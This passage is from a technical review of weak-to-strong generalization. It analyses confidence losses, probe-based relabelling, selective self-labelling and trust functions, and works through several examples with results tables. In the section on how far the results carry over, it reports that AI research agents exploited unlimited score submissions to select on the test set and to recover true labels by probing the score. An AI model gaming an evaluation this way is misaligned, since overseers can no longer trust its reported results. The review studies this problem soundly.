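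Small differences in these two tables deserve caution. Xu and colleagues report the best of six settings for the confidence loss, five for the symmetric loss and four for the adaptive loss, while the plain losses had no settings to select from. Their formula for the confidence loss also applies the weight that rises during warm-up to the weak label, whereas Burns and colleagues apply it to the student's own prediction. If the code follows the formula, the student first reinforces its own untrained answers and learns from the supervisor's labels only later, which would be a poor test of the original method.

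### Knowledge, entropy or class balance

The large gains of 2023 have three candidate explanations. The confidence loss may let the student use knowledge that naive finetuning suppresses. It may help simply by making predictions less uncertain. Or the median threshold may give the student information missing from the weak labels, that half of the answers are "correct".

Class balancing can account for only part of the rise in median PGR from 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues found that it made little or no difference for most model pairs and most datasets, though it significantly improved results in a few settings. A rise that large in the median cannot come mainly from a few settings. The balancing looks more like a safeguard against the collapse that a fixed threshold could cause.

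The case for entropy comes from Xu and colleagues. They measure error as cross-entropy to the truth, averaged over the randomness of training, and prove:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (*R* − *H*) + ε

Here *R* is the reverse cross-entropy between the two models, *H* is the average entropy of the student's predictions, and ε depends on how far the student is from a certain average of possible supervisors. Unlike the earlier misfit theorems, this one does not require a convex set or assume that the student can represent the truth. With the other terms fixed, a lower *H* improves the bound, and Xu and colleagues conclude that confident predictions help a student outperform its supervisor.

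However, the other terms also change. *R* − *H* is the reverse KL divergence between student and supervisor, and it grows whether the student becomes confidently right or confidently wrong. Suppose the supervisor assigns the true answer a probability of 0.6. The divergence is about 0.23 for a student that assigns it 0.9 and about 0.55 for a student that assigns it 0.1. Only ε can make the bound reflect that the second student is worse.

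Greater confidence alone does not change a student's accuracy. If every prediction of 0.7 moves to 0.9 and every prediction of 0.3 moves to 0.1, entropy falls but the answers stay the same. PGR on the language tasks is calculated from accuracy, so lower entropy could raise it only by changing what the student learns during training.

Reverse cross-entropy partly tests whether confidence is what matters, because it also favours confident predictions, but in the supervisor's answers instead of the student's. If confidence were what mattered, the two losses should have similar effects. They did on the chat data, where neither had much effect. On images, the stronger student gained from the confidence loss, but reverse cross-entropy lowered its score by 12 points. This favours the explanation that the confidence loss works by drawing on the student's own knowledge, though the comparison used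 only one student and the version of the loss is uncertain.

Greater confidence may also worsen the student's calibration. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student that closely imitates its supervisor must have a similar calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For two classes, the two models' errors can differ by at most √(1 − e^(−*D*)), where *D* is the KL divergence between the models. This limit is about 10 percentage points when *D* is 0.01 and about 31 when *D* is 0.1. The confidence loss makes the student imitate its supervisor less, which allows their calibration errors to differ more, so the student's calibration could improve or get worse.

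The confidence loss may make students overconfident. At a weight of 0.75, every target is at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, so a student that reached its targets would be at least 75% sure of every answer. If the weak labels were all 80% confident and the student agreed with 80% of them, its average confidence would be 92%, even if only 86% of its answers were right. Yao and colleagues found larger calibration errors in larger students even without the confidence loss, in experiments with Pythia and GPT-2 models.

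The size of the loss's effect is the best evidence that it recovers knowledge. At large gaps, perfect early stopping would have added about 15 points of PGR to naive finetuning, so naive students were far from the ceiling even at their best. The confidence loss added about 55 points at the largest gap, so it must do more than keep the student from forgetting what it had shown during naive finetuning. Reinforcing the student's own answers seems to bring out right answers that it never gave under naive finetuning. The probe experiment showed that such answers were often present in the student's activations, although it covered only naively finetuned students. Probes on students trained with the confidence loss would show whether the loss brings their answers into line with what their activations represent.

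The loss does not distinguish between answers that come from the student's own knowledge and answers copied from its supervisor. When Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the prompt, the student could learn to repeat it during the warm-up, while the loss still gave the student's own predictions little weight. After that, the confidence loss would reinforce the copied answer, which would explain why almost none of its benefit remained in that test.

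## Correcting weak labels with the student's own beliefs

The confidence loss corrects weak labels implicitly, by letting the student's current answer outweigh them during training. Other methods change the training set itself. They compare each weak label with the student's beliefs, replace or drop the labels that look wrong, and train the student on the result.

As in Li and Cai's example, disagreement alone does not show which model is right, so favoring the student's answer requires some other reason to trust the student.

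### Probes and retraining on the student's own labels

EleutherAI tried some of the simplest versions, again with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It trained two kinds of probe on activations from the middle of the pretrained student, with the weak labels as targets. One was linear, with a penalty on large weights. The other predicted each input's label from the 50 training inputs with the most similar activations. EleutherAI hoped these constrained probes would follow whatever was most salient in the activations and avoid reproducing the supervisor's mistakes.

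EleutherAI used the probes to answer test questions directly, to relabel the student's training data, and to drop the 10% of training examples on which the probe and the weak label disagreed most. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. They occasionally beat it, but on some datasets their PGR was extremely low. Changing the penalty, the number of neighbours or the layer did not improve the results.

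The filter could not have helped much. If 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, dropping 100 of the wrong ones still leaves 22% of the rest wrong. The probes were also trained on weak labels, whereas the successful probe of Burns and colleagues was trained on true ones. A probe that has learned the supervisor's systematic errors will reproduce them and flag other examples instead.

EleutherAI also tried strong-to-strong training, in which a trained student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy of the student learns from the new labels. This should limit the damage from overfitting, because even a copy that imitated its labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student. Two rounds of relabelling brought no consistent improvement.

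One likely reason is that relabelling removes only the errors that the first student overrode. The errors it copied stay in the data, along with any new mistakes it made. The first student learned to make all of these errors, so they may be easier for the second copy of the same pretrained model to fit than the supervisor's original mistakes.

### Letting the student answer the questions its supervisor finds hard

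Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, use the student's answers more selectively. They worked with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B. Their method has four steps:

1. The supervisor writes ten worked solutions to each question. The most common answer becomes the weak label, and the share of solutions that reach it measures the supervisor's consistency.
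2. The student trains on the questions where this consistency is above a threshold.
3. The trained student answers the discarded questions, and the method keeps the answers it gives most consistently.
4. A fresh copy of the student trains on both sets of answers.

The first two steps raise the share of correct labels but discard hard questions. On MATH's five-level scale, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the threshold rose. The third step brings back some of the discarded questions, now labeled by the student.

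Shi and colleagues published results for every pair of thresholds they tried, so we can check how often the student's answers helped. The last two rows below compare each run with the run that used the same filtered weak labels alone:

| | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.8% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 11.4% |
| Student, all weak labels | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
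| Student, filtered weak labels (best run) | 80.3% | 34.4% | 71.1% | 21.2% |
| Student, with its own answers added (best run) | 81.5% | 35.2% | 72.9% | 21.8% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% | 33.2% | 75.7% | 19.6% |
| Runs that the student's answers improved | 16 of 16 | 4 of 15 | 12 of 16 | 8 of 13 |
| Average change in points | +0.8 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 |

Three of the four best runs beat the ceiling, with PGRs of 1.21 to 1.27. But Shi and colleagues picked these runs by their test scores, and their MATH test had only 500 questions, so the rise from 34.4% to 35.2% is a difference of four questions. On a larger MATH test, the PGR of DeepSeek's best run fell from 1.27 to 1.07. The student's answers still improved 9 of the 10 DeepSeek runs rechecked on that test, so the small test may understate the benefit for DeepSeek. For Llama on MATH, the answers made results worse on average.

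The student's answers also needed filtering. When Shi and colleagues added all of its GSM8K answers, Llama's accuracy fell in three of four runs and stayed the same in the fourth.

Making the labels requires no true answers, but choosing the thresholds does, because a threshold that works well for one model may not work for another. For Llama on MATH, the best threshold in the second step was 70%. For DeepSeek, the same threshold gave 16.4%, slightly worse than training on every weak label.

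### Predicting whether the student knows

Consistency is an indirect sign of knowledge, since a student can give the same wrong answer every time. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead train the student to predict the probability that it can answer a question correctly, which they call P(IK), where IK stands for "I know".

To train this prediction, they ask the student questions from ARC, a science dataset with true labels, and record which ones it gets right. The student then learns to tell the two groups apart. On the target task, where it has only weak labels, its own answer replaces the weak label if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise, the method keeps the weak label but adjusts it slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the same batch:

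new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of similar questions

If the weak label gives "correct" a probability of 0.2 and similar questions average 0.9, the new label is 0.27. This adjustment can change the favoured answer only when the weak label is between about 0.44 and 0.56, so nearly all overriding must come from the student's own answers.

Lang, Huang and Li trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments. They compared their method with naive finetuning and five other losses, including the confidence loss and reverse KL:

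| Supervisor | Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Naive finetuning | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| GPT-2 | Best other loss | 82.2% | 66.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-2 | Selective method | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 1.8B | Naive finetuning | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Qwen 1.8B | Best other loss | 89.6% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 1.8B | Selective method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

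The selective method came first in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.4 points, with PGRs from 0.15 to 0.71. It also had an advantage over the other losses, because its student learned from ARC's true labels. In a control experiment with the Qwen supervisor, the student still learned to predict P(IK) but trained on the original weak labels. It reached 90.0%, 82.6% and 82.3% on the three tasks. The label changes themselves added only 0.6 to 1.6 points over this control.

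The method also depends on the student's self-knowledge carrying over from ARC to the target task. The researchers measured this with ROC AUC, which here shows how well P(IK) ranks questions the student gets right above those it gets wrong, with 50% being chance.

| Target task | Trained on the same task | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 92% | 89% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 88% | 80% |
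| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 85% | 79% |
| Winogrande (harder everyday reasoning) | 73% | 64% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 69% | 48% |

A student can therefore learn from one science dataset when to trust itself on another, but the prediction was useless on maths. It also fails where failure would do the most harm, because the student was much less accurate on the two lowest tasks in the table than on the science and CosmosQA questions.

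### Judging the supervisor instead of the student

*Trust Functions* also uses true labels from another dataset. It trains a small network on them to predict whether a weak label is correct, using the supervisor's internal activations as it finishes its answer. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest predicted reliability, and its own beliefs play no part in choosing them.

For multiple-choice questions, the judge learned from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and then scored weak labels on five other datasets. For maths, it learned on MATH and scored answers to harder olympiad problems, while for chess it trained and worked on different puzzles from the same collection. These are some of the results:

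| Supervisor → student | Task | Student before training | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B → 13B | Multiple choice | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | Multiple choice | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | Maths | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| OLMo2 1B → 13B | Chess | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
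| Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | Chess | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The paper measures progress from the student's starting point, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's accuracy. The two measures differ greatly in the first row, where the supervisor scores only 43.1%. Random weak labels recover 12% of the improvement that true labels bring, but their PGR would be 0.83 because the student was already far better than its supervisor before it saw any labels.

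In the last row, the student scored higher with trusted weak labels than with true ones, mostly because of which puzzles the judge selected. When the researchers trained the student on the same selected puzzles with their true labels, it scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% when trained on an equal number of other puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but choosing puzzles only to match that difficulty did not help the largest students.

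The judge needs a fair number of true labels. In chess, its ROC AUC was 76% with 100 labelled examples, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000. The multiple-choice experiments also used the target task's true labels to decide how many weak labels to keep, but not which ones. A judge trained on chess scored only 56% on multiple-choice questions, so it had learned little about the supervisor's mistakes in general.

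### Methods from automated researchers

Wen and colleagues looked for methods that use neither true labels nor a labelled source task. Their supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and their student, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on those judgements. The AI agents that raised the best PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 were nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They spent a combined 800 hours inventing methods, running experiments and sending predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Four of their methods drew on the student's beliefs:

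| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Gives little weight to labels that conflict with a pattern found in the student's activations | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Combines each label with the student's own preference by Bayes' rule | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half that fits best with how the student represents the inputs | 0.75 |
| Epiplexity | Replaces them with predictions from copies of the student, and softens those it finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

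Like EleutherAI's unsuccessful filter, overlap density uses a probe and the labels of similar inputs. But it applied its probes only to examples they had not been trained on, and it dropped half of the data instead of a tenth. These differences may explain the better result, but the different models or the agents' repeated access to the scores could also explain it.

The method with a PGR of 0.93 starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the student's activations that behaves like a judgement of the two replies, so the answer should swap when the replies swap places. The search requires no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most weak labels. After a first round of training, the method makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make the student's answers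 more confident and more consistent when the replies are swapped.

Consistency of this kind does not guarantee truth. A student that always preferred the longer reply would pass the swapping test perfectly.

### Working out a posterior by hand

The EM posterior method shows most clearly when the student's belief should override the weak label. It prompts the base model, which is the student before finetuning, to choose between replies A and B. The margin is the model's log odds for A over B, averaged over several prompts and both orders of the replies. A margin of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a prior probability of 0.8 that A is better.

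The method also estimates how often the supervisor gives each label when A is better and when B is better. These rates vary from one comparison to the next, depending on features such as the supervisor's confidence and how stable the base model's answer is. Suppose that, for one comparison, the supervisor says B. For comparisons like it, the supervisor says B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. Bayes' rule gives:

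odds on A = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.7) ≈ 2.29

The posterior probability that A is better is 2.29 / 3.29, or about 0.70, so the student trains on a label that favours A even though the supervisor chose B. The result depends on both sources:

| Prior that A is better | Supervisor says B when A is better | Supervisor says B when B is better | Posterior that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40% | 70% | 0.70 |
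| 0.80 | 10% | 90% | 0.31 |
| 0.55 | 40% | 70% | 0.41 |

When the supervisor is more reliable or the base model is less certain, the method keeps the supervisor's answer. After training the student on these posteriors, the method uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and recalculate the labels. It does this twice. Alternating between these steps is called expectation-maximisation (EM).

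The uncertain step is estimating the error rates without true labels. The method chooses the rates that make the observed weak labels most likely, given the base model's prior. In a simplified case with independent errors, suppose the two models agree on 62% of comparisons. At least two explanations fit:

| Base model's accuracy | Supervisor's accuracy | Agreement | Base model is right when they disagree |
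|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 62% | 63% |
| 65% | 90% | 62% | 17% |

The student should usually override the supervisor in the upper row and almost always defer in the lower row. The agreement rate is the same in both, so the method has to rely on the base model's confidence to tell the two cases apart. If the base model is 80% confident but right only 65% of the time, the method will underestimate the supervisor's accuracy and overwrite correct labels. If the base model and supervisor share a misconception, they will agree on the wrong answer and nothing will prompt a correction.

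### How far the results carry over

With unlimited submissions, the agents could use the test set to choose between methods. Some trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Some also worked out true labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues found that only a strict limit on submissions, about 10 over hundreds of hours, stopped this. The PGR of 0.97 may therefore partly reflect selection on the test set.

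Tests on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well two of the leading methods worked for judging maths solutions and computer code. The researchers allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned baseline was about half as high. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot answers, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

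The production trial used the EM posterior method rather than the one with a PGR of 0.97. On Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy on new helpfulness comparisons rose by 0.5 points, which was within noise. The base model's margins were too small to change the labels much. In the worked example, the posterior favours A only if the prior exceeds 64%, so a model whose prior is rarely that strong will rarely override a label.

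Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the base model knew because they only asked it to name A or B in a single step. Letting it reason before answering might produce larger margins. If so, the model had knowledge that was not salient enough to use, much as a probe can find right answers that a finetuned student does not give.

### Overriding where the student knows little

If the student's prior is 0.5 for each of two answers, the posterior depends only on the weak label. Following that label is then the student's best choice, even though some weak labels are wrong.

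Suppose a student is right on 95% of the inputs in a familiar area, which makes up 60% of a task, and on 55% of the rest. Its supervisor is right on 70% in both areas. Even a method that knew exactly where to trust the student could do no better here than use its answers in the familiar area and weak labels elsewhere:

| Source of labels | Wrong labels, familiar area | Wrong labels, unfamiliar area | Labels that are right |
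|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor only | 18% of all labels | 12% | 70% |
| Student only | 3% | 18% | 79% |
| Student where familiar, supervisor elsewhere | 3% | 12% | 85% |

The combination removes most of the supervisor's errors in the familiar area but none in the area unfamiliar to the student. The errors in the unfamiliar area now make up four fifths of all the wrong labels, so more training on the combined labels could still teach the student the supervisor's misconceptions about that area.

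Dropping doubtful labels, as trust functions do, can at least keep those errors out of the training data. The student must then generalise from the remaining inputs, and checking whether it has done so correctly again requires true labels. EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion because its results varied so much between datasets. Even when a student generalises as intended, confirming this requires a signal more reliable than the human supervision that the student is supposed to surpass.
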